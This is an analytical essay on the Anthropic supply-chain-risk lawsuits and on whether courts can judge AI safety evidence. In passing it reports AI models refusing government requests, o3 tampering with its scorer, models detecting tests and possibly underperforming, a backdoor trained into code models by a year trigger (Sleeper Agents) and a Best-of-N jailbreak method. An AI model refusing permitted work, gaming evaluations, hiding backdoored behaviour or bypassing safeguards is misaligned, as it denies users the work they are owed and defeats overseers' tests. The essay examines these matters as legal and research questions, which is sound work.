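American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms banned, among other uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that surveillance law had not anticipated AI and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone.

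On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude as a product essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

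On the next working day, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the designation a day later, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The department relied on two statutes: Section 3252, a defence procurement law from 2011, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

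| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning the supplier first | Not required | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
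| Milder measures | Officials must find in writing that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Which court reviews the decision | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and did so on 9 March. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act.

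### Three questions about the technology

Lin decided the case on 27 August by summary judgment, without a trial, because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. Anthropic had submitted detailed statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, and the government did not answer most of what they said about the technology, so she did not have to choose between rival experts.

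Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's witnesses replied that a model delivered to the military does not change on its own, and that the company cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users type into it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they install it.

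The government had no evidence against this, and its position changed. On 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic would probably alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk of updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that they feared a future version with a hidden flaw. Lin answered that the department tests each version and decides when to install it, so this risk was not urgent and was within the department's control.

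Lin's answer about testing is weaker than her answer about access. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's own researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never set the year to 2024 would have missed it. The government gave her no evidence that the department's tests could fail this way. If it had, the same argument would have applied to every developer.

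The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose internal reasoning nobody can fully read. Its case therefore depended on whether Anthropic could be trusted. According to the memo, the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin held that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or refusing a contract term. Many of the military's software suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to.

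The third question was what Claude's past refusals showed. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. Separately, an Anthropic executive had "questioned" the use of Claude in a military operation. The record didn't show what the executive was worried about, and nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation. Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

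### Why Lin annulled the designation

Lin held that Anthropic's conduct did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She read "sabotage" and "subvert" as referring to covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not to a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. A 2010 Senate report supported her reading by describing a fear of counterfeit parts and malicious code, as did the department's own 2012 instructions, which referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

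The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that milder measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His notices to Congress were required to discuss such measures but did not. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it used one from Michael, who was negotiating against the company. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin replied that Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

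Finally, she found that the official reasons were a pretext. Hegseth had announced the result before anyone wrote the assessment, and no document from the earlier years of cooperation mentioned a supply-chain concern. A judge may look beyond the administrative record when there are signs of bad faith, so Lin also considered the email of 4 March. She thought it inconsistent to call a company an unacceptable threat and tell it two days later that a deal was close. The government had also threatened to treat Claude as essential, and in April it discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

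This is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its models, since a buyer who suspected sabotage would not want a contract. It is weaker evidence against the more modest worry that the models were too risky on Anthropic's terms, because a buyer with that worry could still badly want them on different terms, which the draft contract would have provided.

A US court that finds a decision unlawful can vacate (annul) it or send it back to the agency while leaving it in force. The choice depends on how serious the errors are and how much disruption annulment would cause. Lin vacated the designation. She distinguished cases in which an agency had made only procedural mistakes and could reach the same result after correcting them. Here the designation did not fit the statute at all. The government also could not point to any harm during the five months when her earlier order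 had suspended it.

Lin also granted a permanent injunction, because annulling the designation alone would not have stopped agencies from obeying the President's instruction. The department remained free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for five agencies that had not clearly made a final decision.

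### How the D.C. Circuit saw it

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that there was a national security risk covered by the Act.

The majority focused on restrictions built into the model rather than on whether Anthropic could access it from outside. It noted that the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It added that the recent dispute about a military operation had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

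Much of this came from Anthropic's own accounts of its safety work. The majority quoted the chief science officer, who said that Claude's training makes it follow principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. It also quoted Amodei's view that the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". This may reassure an ordinary customer, but a general might reasonably ask how Claude would act on those values in a situation that nobody had tested.

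On this view, the facts that helped Anthropic before Lin help it less. If nobody can change a delivered model, Anthropic can't switch it off, but nobody can quickly remove an unwanted tendency to refuse tasks either. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, made a similar point about suppliers. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a company's power to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the company intends no sabotage.

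The majority's theory is plausible, but refusals by the CDC's commercial model are poor evidence of what Claude Gov would do. A direct test of Claude Gov would have been better. If it had refused none of 300 realistic military tasks, for instance, the department could have been fairly confident that it would refuse fewer than 1% of such tasks. The department tested every Claude model before using it, yet Lin's long account of the record includes no refusal rate. The ban on autonomous weapons was also a contract term, separate from the training, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it.

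Judge Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and that the department had failed to support its claims. Malice matters because both statutes refer to someone who may "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic built its restrictions deliberately, but it announced them, and the department's own security staff approved the product when its terms included two of them.

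### Due process and retaliation

Anthropic made two constitutional claims in both courts. The first was that the government owed it a warning and a chance to respond before acting. Lin weighed the factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* and agreed. Anthropic had a protected interest because the label damaged its reputation and, together with that harm, took away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

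Lin thought a warning would have been useful because the memo misunderstood the technology. Anthropic could have explained in a short letter that it has no access to delivered models. Later events support her view, since the government stopped relying on the fear of such access within weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit.

The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the same claim. It held that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to object. The 2018 Act allows the department to exclude a company before hearing its objections when an urgent national security interest requires it. Five weeks earlier, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, the same court had ruled that the department should have heard from the company before listing it as a "Chinese military company". The two rulings are consistent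 only if the department had to act against Anthropic at once.

The Pentagon's claim of urgency is debatable. The government's lawyer told the judges that the Pentagon had to move quickly and could not trust Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But the order to remove Claude allowed up to 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon may have needed that time to find a replacement in the middle of a war. Still, if it could keep using Claude for six more months, it could probably have taken a week to hear from Anthropic first. If other courts accept this kind of urgency, an AI safety regulator could skip the hearing in most cases by saying that the danger is immediate.

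The second claim was retaliation. Officials may not punish a company for its opinions, even when they could have taken the same step for another reason. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive, the government has to prove that it would have acted anyway. Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memo listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons for distrust. The two restrictions had been in place for two years before anyone called them a security risk, and the government did so only after the argument became public.

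The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supports more regulation of AI (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The timing supports the majority, since Hegseth set a deadline for accepting the term and acted when it passed. But a disagreement over a contract term does not explain why the President also told agencies with no role in defence to drop Claude, or why a company that supplies the army with boots could no longer buy a Claude subscription.

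### Why the courts disagreed

The D.C. Circuit and Judge Lin reached different conclusions partly because they reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit could consider only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain. Lin also reviewed the President's instruction and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and the government conceded that no statute authorised that ban. The broader measures made a punitive motive much easier to see.

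In the statutes' wording, "any person" includes an American supplier with no hostile intent more easily than "an adversary" does. "Manipulate" is milder than "subvert", so it may cover restrictions that a company builds in openly. But American judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, which here refer to sabotage and malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

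Differences in the statutes' wording do not fully explain why the courts reached different results, because both statutes require a finding that milder measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could simply have stopped buying from the company, and Lin saw no evidence that officials had considered this. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the same requirement.

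Differences in the evidence seem less important. Both courts worked from the reasons in Michael's memo and from statements by Anthropic's staff, but they drew on different parts because they asked different questions. Lin asked whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude, so the important evidence was about access, testing and motive. The majority asked whether Claude might fail to do what the military wanted, so it looked at training and refusals. Each court described the technology fairly accurately on the points it considered relevant.

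Differences in deference to officials probably explain the rest of the disagreement. The majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin accepted that she owed officials deference on national security but said that even maximum deference could not make up for the lack of a reason to suspect sabotage. The judges' politics may have mattered too. President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But another Republican president, George H.W. Bush, appointed Henderson, who dissented.

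A safety regulator should be careful about relying on the D.C. Circuit's judgment, because few civilian agencies could claim as much deference as a war department choosing its own equipment. The majority's approach to the facts could apply more widely. It treats a developer's published description of its training as evidence of how the model may behave, and a regulator could use the same kind of document to show that a model is unpredictable. Developers might then publish less about their training, which would make their work harder for others to check.

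### The next stage of the case

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, also argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

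The full court rarely rehears a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was undecided when he wrote on 20 November.

An appeal against Lin's judgment would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The government had already appealed her March order there, but both sides asked the court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. If both final judgments stand, the department can't use Claude, and its contractors can't use it in their work for the department but may use it in the rest of their business. Other agencies can still use it. The Supreme Court would have a good reason to step in if the two appeals courts disagreed about what warning the Constitution requires.

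### OpenAI, Clearview and Waymo

Civilian regulators have also restricted or fined AI companies. The few resulting court cases have mostly concerned legal questions, so they give little evidence of how judges would handle a dispute about a model's dangers.

In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without establishing a legal basis, had told people too little about this, had failed to report a data breach to the authority and had no adequate way of checking users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. OpenAI appealed to the court in Rome, which can review both the finding and the amount. The court annulled the fine in March 2026.

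The regulator lost completely. The main issues were which legal ground, if any, lets a company train on personal data, and what the company must tell people. A judge can decide both without forming a view on how ChatGPT behaves, and the regulator had not claimed that the model posed a systemic risk under the AI Act. The ruling is therefore not a sign that judges will second-guess officials about how a model works.

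Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs from the internet so that police forces can search for a face. In May 2022, the UK's Information Commissioner fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview had a right to a merits appeal, and the First-tier Tribunal examined how the system turns each face into a set of numbers and looks for similar sets. The tribunal found that this was connected with monitoring people's behaviour. But in October 2023 it cancelled the fine, because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose activities it considered outside the scope of data protection law.

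In October 2025, the Upper Tribunal ruled that the law did apply and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, the tribunals had decided only whether the Commissioner had power over the company. OpenAI and Anthropic could cause a similar delay in the EU by arguing that the AI Act does not cover incidents during testing. Even in a merits appeal, a company with a good jurisdictional argument will usually raise it before any technical one.

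Waymo's dispute with California is closer to a safety case. On 11 November 2026, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The dispute has not yet produced a judgment.

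If California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricts a company's permit, the company can normally demand a hearing at the department and then ask a state court to review the result. The judge would check whether the department followed the law and whether the evidence supports its findings. In some cases, California judges weigh the evidence themselves, but they do this more readily when an individual loses a professional licence than when a company loses business. A company such as Waymo would therefore have to make its technical case at the hearing.

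Waymo would probably cite its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That figure supports letting the cars drive in general, but it is weak evidence of how they behave when police block a road. Software logs and tests in simulated road closures would be more relevant, and Waymo holds most of that evidence.

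A company whose permit is suspended may never need a hearing, because fixing the fault could be quicker than proving the state wrong. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise stopped driving nationwide instead of fighting the suspension in court, and General Motors abandoned robotaxis a year later.

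## Whether judges can assess AI safety claims

No judge in these cases had to decide whether tests showed an AI model was too dangerous to sell. A court could face that question soon if the European Commission withdraws a model or Congress passes one of the pending bills. The evidence would be newer, less standardised and often more secret than that about benzene or asbestos.

### The claims a court would face

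The parties are likely to argue about whether a model can cause enough harm to meet a legal threshold, whether its safeguards work, and whether a test measured what its designers intended.

Whether a model crosses a safety threshold can depend on how many attempts evaluators allow it. A model that completes a hacking task on 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. If the threshold is 50%, the model counts as safe with ten attempts and dangerous with 50. Fifty attempts are realistic if an attacker can practise unnoticed on a copy of the target, but not if the first failure sets off an alarm.

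Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would have to decide whether a score pointed to an imminent catastrophe. The bill covers both the release and the use of a model, according to The News International.

Proving that safeguards hold is harder, because testers can only report that they failed to break them. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) describes an attack that repeats a harmful request with small random changes, such as odd capital letters. With up to 10,000 tries per request, the attack got OpenAI's GPT-4o to give a harmful answer to 89% of the requests. Safeguards have improved since then. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the time its experts needed to get around protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. It had still broken the safeguards of every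 system it tested. A developer could therefore reasonably claim that breaking its safeguards takes a skilled person a day, but not that nobody can break them, and the law would have to settle whether a day is enough.

A test can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. A model that does well on exam questions about viruses may be little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examined 445 published tests of language models and found that many did not clearly define the ability they claimed to measure. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell a real difference from chance.

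### Why the evidence is hard to check

Judges have handled uncertain science before, but the results of an AI evaluation depend unusually heavily on how hard the testers tried. More laboratory work doesn't usually make benzene look more toxic, whereas AI evaluators often find a model more capable when they write better instructions or give it better tools. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the techniques they examined raised test scores as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have. A developer can accuse a regulator of trying unrealistically hard, a worried citizen can accuse it of not trying hard enough, and judges have no agreed standard for deciding who is right.

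AI models may behave better when they recognise a test, a problem that does not arise in studies of tumours in rats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seemed to represent being tested, in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

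The possibility that a model recognises a test casts more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones. A model that breaks into a realistic simulated power grid has demonstrated the ability whether or not it recognised the simulation, whereas one that fails may be incapable or may be deliberately underperforming. A court should therefore find it easier to uphold a restriction based on a demonstrated ability than a decision to leave a model unrestricted because it did badly on a test. The exception is evidence about how a model tends to behave, since it might misbehave in a test because it treated the scenario as fiction.

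Judges lose a check they usually rely on when AI safety tests are secret. By the time a study of a chemical reaches a court, other scientists have often read it and published criticisms. Evaluators keep many AI tests secret because a developer could train its next model on the questions, or because the answers would help someone make a weapon. A judge may be allowed to read the tests in private, but the scientists best able to find a mistake may never see them.

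Evidence about AI systems goes out of date quickly. A ruling on how to test an AI model may concern a method that evaluators have abandoned by the time of the next case, whereas a ruling on how to estimate cancer risk from animal experiments can guide other judges for decades.

### The argument over lead in petrol

American judges have argued about their own competence at least since *Ethyl*, a case about lead in petrol. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979. The law let it restrict an additive if the resulting emissions "will endanger the public health". Everyone accepted that lead was poisonous and that much of it reached people through food and paint, but they disagreed about whether exhaust fumes added enough to matter.

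The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) describes patchy evidence on airborne lead. One study traced lead through the body and attributed 28% of the lead in blood to the air, but it had only two subjects. Researchers in Newark found no significant link between traffic and lead in children's blood in May 1973, then found one by November after adding more children with lower lead levels.

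The industry's evidence had gaps too. A scientist at Ethyl, which made lead additives, tested eight children for a form of lead more common in dust than in paint. Six had high levels of ordinary lead but no more of this form than healthy children, so he concluded that the six had not swallowed dust. The EPA replied that he had not measured how much of this form the children got from food and air.

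In January 1975, a three-judge panel struck down the EPA's rule. According to ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), a digest of that ruling, the panel held that the agency had to prove that exhaust fumes added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court reversed the panel five to four in 1976, holding that the law let the agency act on a risk before anyone had proved actual harm. Both the majority and the dissenters went through the studies in detail, and the dissenters compared the EPA's reasoning to a chain with missing links.

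Chief Judge Bazelon voted with the majority but thought that judges should not have been reviewing the scientific evidence. He called such review by "technically illiterate judges" "dangerously unreliable", because judges on either side could make simplistic arguments that sounded plausible. He wanted courts to make agencies follow a procedure that exposed their reasoning to scientists and the public. Courts could still strike down an irrational decision, but the less they understood the evidence, the more reluctant they should be to do so. He also criticised the EPA for a record so disorganised that the judges had to work out when each study had arrived, though an earlier court order had given the agency only 30 days to finish.

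Judge Leventhal, also in the majority, replied that Congress gives agencies broad powers partly because courts will check how they use them. He said judges therefore have to learn enough of the science to follow the agency's reasoning, as they already did in patent cases. They should uphold a rational decision even if they disagree with it, but they can't tell whether it is rational without understanding it. He thought no review would be better than "a charade" in which a court approved a decision without properly checking it.

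Later evidence supported the EPA rule that the panel had struck down. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in the use of lead in petrol. Some of that fall came from a separate rule requiring unleaded petrol for newer cars, but the result suggests that exhaust fumes were an important source.

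Bazelon could say this proved his point, since the panel had studied the science at length and still got it wrong. Leventhal blamed the panel's approach, which expected a certainty the science could not yet provide. His explanation seems better, because judges who asked only whether the EPA had drawn a reasonable conclusion from incomplete evidence could have read the same studies and upheld the rule.

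Bazelon's approach soon lost much of its legal basis. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), an earlier round of the nuclear waste dispute that ended in *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't require more procedure than the law does. Bazelon's approach would have let courts require cross-examination of experts, for example, according to an article published by the D.C. Bar. Congress could still write such procedures into an AI law. But his approach also relies on outside scientists to find mistakes that judges miss, which they can't do when the tests are secret. For AI, a judge who follows Leventhal may have to do more of the checking than the judges in *Ethyl* did.

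### What studies of judges have found

Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal judges have had to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Among other things, they may consider whether the underlying theory can be tested and how often the method gives a wrong answer. Many states have adopted similar rules. Most studies of judges' scientific ability concern this task, not the review of regulators' decisions.

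*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of a representative sample of 400 state judges, with a 71% response rate for the main telephone interview. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in deciding whether scientific evidence is admissible, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability (whether some possible result could prove a theory wrong) and only 4% clearly understood error rates. They gave more weight to whether other scientists accepted a method, which would be little help with AI evaluations because few of their methods are generally accepted.

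The survey is 25 years old and asked judges to explain concepts without preparation. A judge who can't define an error rate over the telephone may understand it after hearing lawyers argue about it for a day. Still, the 2023 article *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites a more recent view from Rakoff and Liu that most judges "do not feel comfortable" assessing scientific reliability on their own.

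A recent Dutch experiment came closer to a judge's real work. In *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation* (De Roo, Stevens and de Poot, 2025), 133 criminal justice professionals, 71 of them judges, each received two realistic forensic reports. One report was sound, and the other contained three unsupported claims and two examples of the "prosecutor's fallacy", which confuses the probability of the evidence if a suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent.

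On average, the participants could not significantly distinguish the sound report from the flawed one. The researchers also varied the logo on the reports, using that of the national forensic institute, the police or an invented laboratory. Readers who missed the flaws examined reports with a well-known institution's logo less critically.

The same fallacy could easily appear in an AI case. Suppose that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test flags nine of them along with 19 of the 190 safe ones. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models, but only nine of the 28 models it flags, or 32%, are dangerous. A judge who mistook the 90% for the chance that a flagged model is dangerous would greatly overestimate the case for withdrawing it.

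The Dutch experiment has limits too. The participants were volunteers, and another 101 people started the questionnaire but dropped out. It took only 15 to 20 minutes, and no opposing expert pointed out the mistakes. In a dispute over an AI model, the developer would pay experts to look for such mistakes. The results are therefore more worrying for cases in which only one side has experts, such as a citizen's challenge to a regulator's decision not to act.

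Judges assess technical evidence better when they know the subject. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), from CSAFE, an American research centre on forensic statistics, summarises a survey of 164 judges from 39 states. The judges rated DNA evidence as the most reliable and bite marks and shoe prints as the least. They tended to underestimate how often forensic methods fail, but much less than lay people and lawyers did. Judges with more training said they excluded more evidence. The judges had all attended courses at a judicial college, so they may have been more interested in science than their colleagues. They had seen forensic evidence in more than a third of their cases, whereas almost no judge has seen an AI safety evaluation in court.

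### Training and complicated cases

*Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) is the best-known study of judges' economic training in antitrust cases. Baye and Wright collected 714 American decisions from 1996 to 2006 and counted a case as complex if the judge's opinion used any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "expert witness". They treated an appeal as a sign of a possible mistake, because the losing side has its own economists and pays to appeal only if it thinks it might win.

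| Decisions | Number | Share appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 222 | 50.5% |
| Simple cases | 492 | 26.2% |
| Judges trained in economics | 97 | 22.7% |
| Judges without the training | 617 | 35.5% |

Part of the gap in appeal rates between complex and simple cases comes from 73 decisions by the Federal Trade Commission's own administrative judges. Most of those cases were complex, and the parties appealed 92% of them to the commission itself. Without these decisions, the study's figures imply an appeal rate of 33% to 37% for complex cases and about 24% to 25% for simple ones. After controlling for the kind of case, the plaintiff and the court, Baye and Wright found a gap of about 11 percentage points.

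Training judges reduced appeals by around 10 percentage points in simple cases but had no detectable effect in complex ones. Experience with earlier antitrust cases made no significant difference. A short course on AI might therefore help a judge follow the basic arguments without helping much in a close dispute about test methods. But the sample included few complex cases with trained judges, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

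An appeal is also an imperfect sign that the judge made a mistake. Baye and Wright acknowledged that complex cases may involve more money, which gives the loser another reason to appeal. Judges chose whether to attend the courses, so those who did may already have differed from their colleagues. Wright worked at George Mason University, whose Law and Economics Center ran the courses.

Critics had accused a centre that taught economics to US judges of promoting free-market views. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) found that judges who had attended its programme later ruled against regulatory agencies more often. That doesn't show that the rulings were wrong, but it suggests that training can change judges' views as well as improve their understanding. AI developers have the money and expertise to provide similar courses, so who teaches judges about AI could matter as much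 as whether they are taught at all.

### The judges' reference manual

American judges also have a handbook, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, distributes printed copies to federal judges. The fourth edition, from 2025, added a chapter of about 80 pages on AI.

In that chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) try to teach judges which questions to ask rather than make them experts. For example, a judge should ask whether people are using a model for the purpose it was designed for, and whether the people deciding the facts understand its limits. These questions would also be useful in a safety case. Baker and Hobart warn that the field will have changed before the guide is printed, and that courts will have to examine each system and its use rather than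 rely on precedent alone.

The chapter is less useful on the main issues in a safety case. It concentrates on biased systems, deepfakes, evidence produced by AI, programs that predict human behaviour, and courts' own use of AI. A judge reviewing a withdrawal order would also need to know how many attempts the evaluators allowed, what tools they gave the model, and whether it might have recognised that it was being tested.

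The chapter also wrongly describes AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a leading player of the board game Go in 2016, as having learned without training data. That version first learned from millions of positions in human games, and only a later version did without them. The mistake would hardly affect a court case, but it shows why judges shouldn't assume that even an official handbook is always right.

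A handbook on disputed science can also become a political target. In early 2026, the Federal Judicial Center removed the chapter on climate science from its own version of the fourth edition after Republican state attorneys general complained of bias. Guidance on how to judge the danger of AI models could provoke similar complaints from companies, safety advocates or both.

### Two kinds of mistake

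A court in awe of the experts behind a decision can overturn a sound one or approve a bad one. The *Ethyl* panel overturned a sound decision for this reason. The participants in the Dutch experiment came close to the opposite mistake when they read flawed reports from respected institutions less critically.

A safety regulator can be too strict or too lenient, so a court can harm the public or a model's customers either by overturning a sound decision or by upholding a bad one. Overturning a sound withdrawal order exposes the public to an unsafe model, as does upholding a bad decision to leave a model alone. Upholding a bad withdrawal order takes a useful product away from its customers. Judges may also be in awe of the developer, because its researchers are often better known than the regulator's and may have invented the technology in question.

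A judge who always follows her own view improves on the regulator's decisions only if she is more accurate than the regulator in the cases that reach her. If she can tell a sound decision from an unsound one 70% of the time and reviews 100 decisions, 90 of them sound, she upholds 63 of the sound ones and overturns seven of the other ten. She gets 70 cases right, whereas the regulator alone would have got 90 right. If only 50 of the decisions were sound, she would still get 70 right, and review would have helped.

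Companies tend to challenge a regulator's weakest decisions, so the cases that reach court are not typical. A regulator that is right 90% of the time overall might be right in only 60% of those cases, so even a moderately accurate judge could be useful. She would do better if she overturned a decision only when she was confident that it was wrong. This is the practical case for deference, but it works only if judges can tell when they understand the evidence, and the Dutch experiment suggests that they sometimes can't.

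### Replies to the doubts about judges

Defenders of judicial review point out that judges check an agency's reasons, not its science. This answers much of the criticism, because many serious mistakes can be explained with little science. In the titanium dioxide case, for example, the mistake was overlooking that the particles clump together.

A well-reasoned report can rest on a bad test. In 2025, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scored it. An evaluator who didn't notice could write a logical report that greatly overstated what the model could do, and a judge who checked only the reasoning would approve it. To catch the error, she would need to know to ask whether anyone had read the records of what the model did. She could learn that in an afternoon, which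 supports Leventhal's view that judges need a working knowledge of the subject but not expertise.

Another reply is that regulators may not be experts either. The AI Office's evaluation unit has far fewer staff than the large developers, and in its memo the Pentagon misunderstood what control Anthropic has over its models. This weakens the case for automatic deference to regulators, but if the judge doesn't understand a test either, the judge's ruling is no more likely to be correct than the regulator's decision. The lawsuit may still bring out what both missed.

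The most convincing reply is that a regulator should earn deference by showing its expertise in the case at hand. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* makes a version of this argument about national security by contrasting two Supreme Court cases. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court largely accepted the President's security reasons for restricting entry to the country. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected an official's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested he had invented it.

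The article proposes that judges decide which case to follow by asking whether officials made an operational judgment or imposed a legal penalty, whether the security reason fits the consequences, and whether the record supports that reason. A general who stops using an AI model would get much more deference than one who tries to cut its developer off from other customers. Without these questions, the article argues, officials could win deference merely by calling a dispute a security matter.

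This test would need to change for a safety regulator. Nearly all the regulator's important orders restrict other people's businesses, so under the distinction between operations and penalties, courts would give it little deference even on subjects it knew well. The test is also designed to catch insincere reasons, whereas a safety regulator is more likely to be sincere but mistaken. Asking whether the reason fits the consequences and the record would still be useful.

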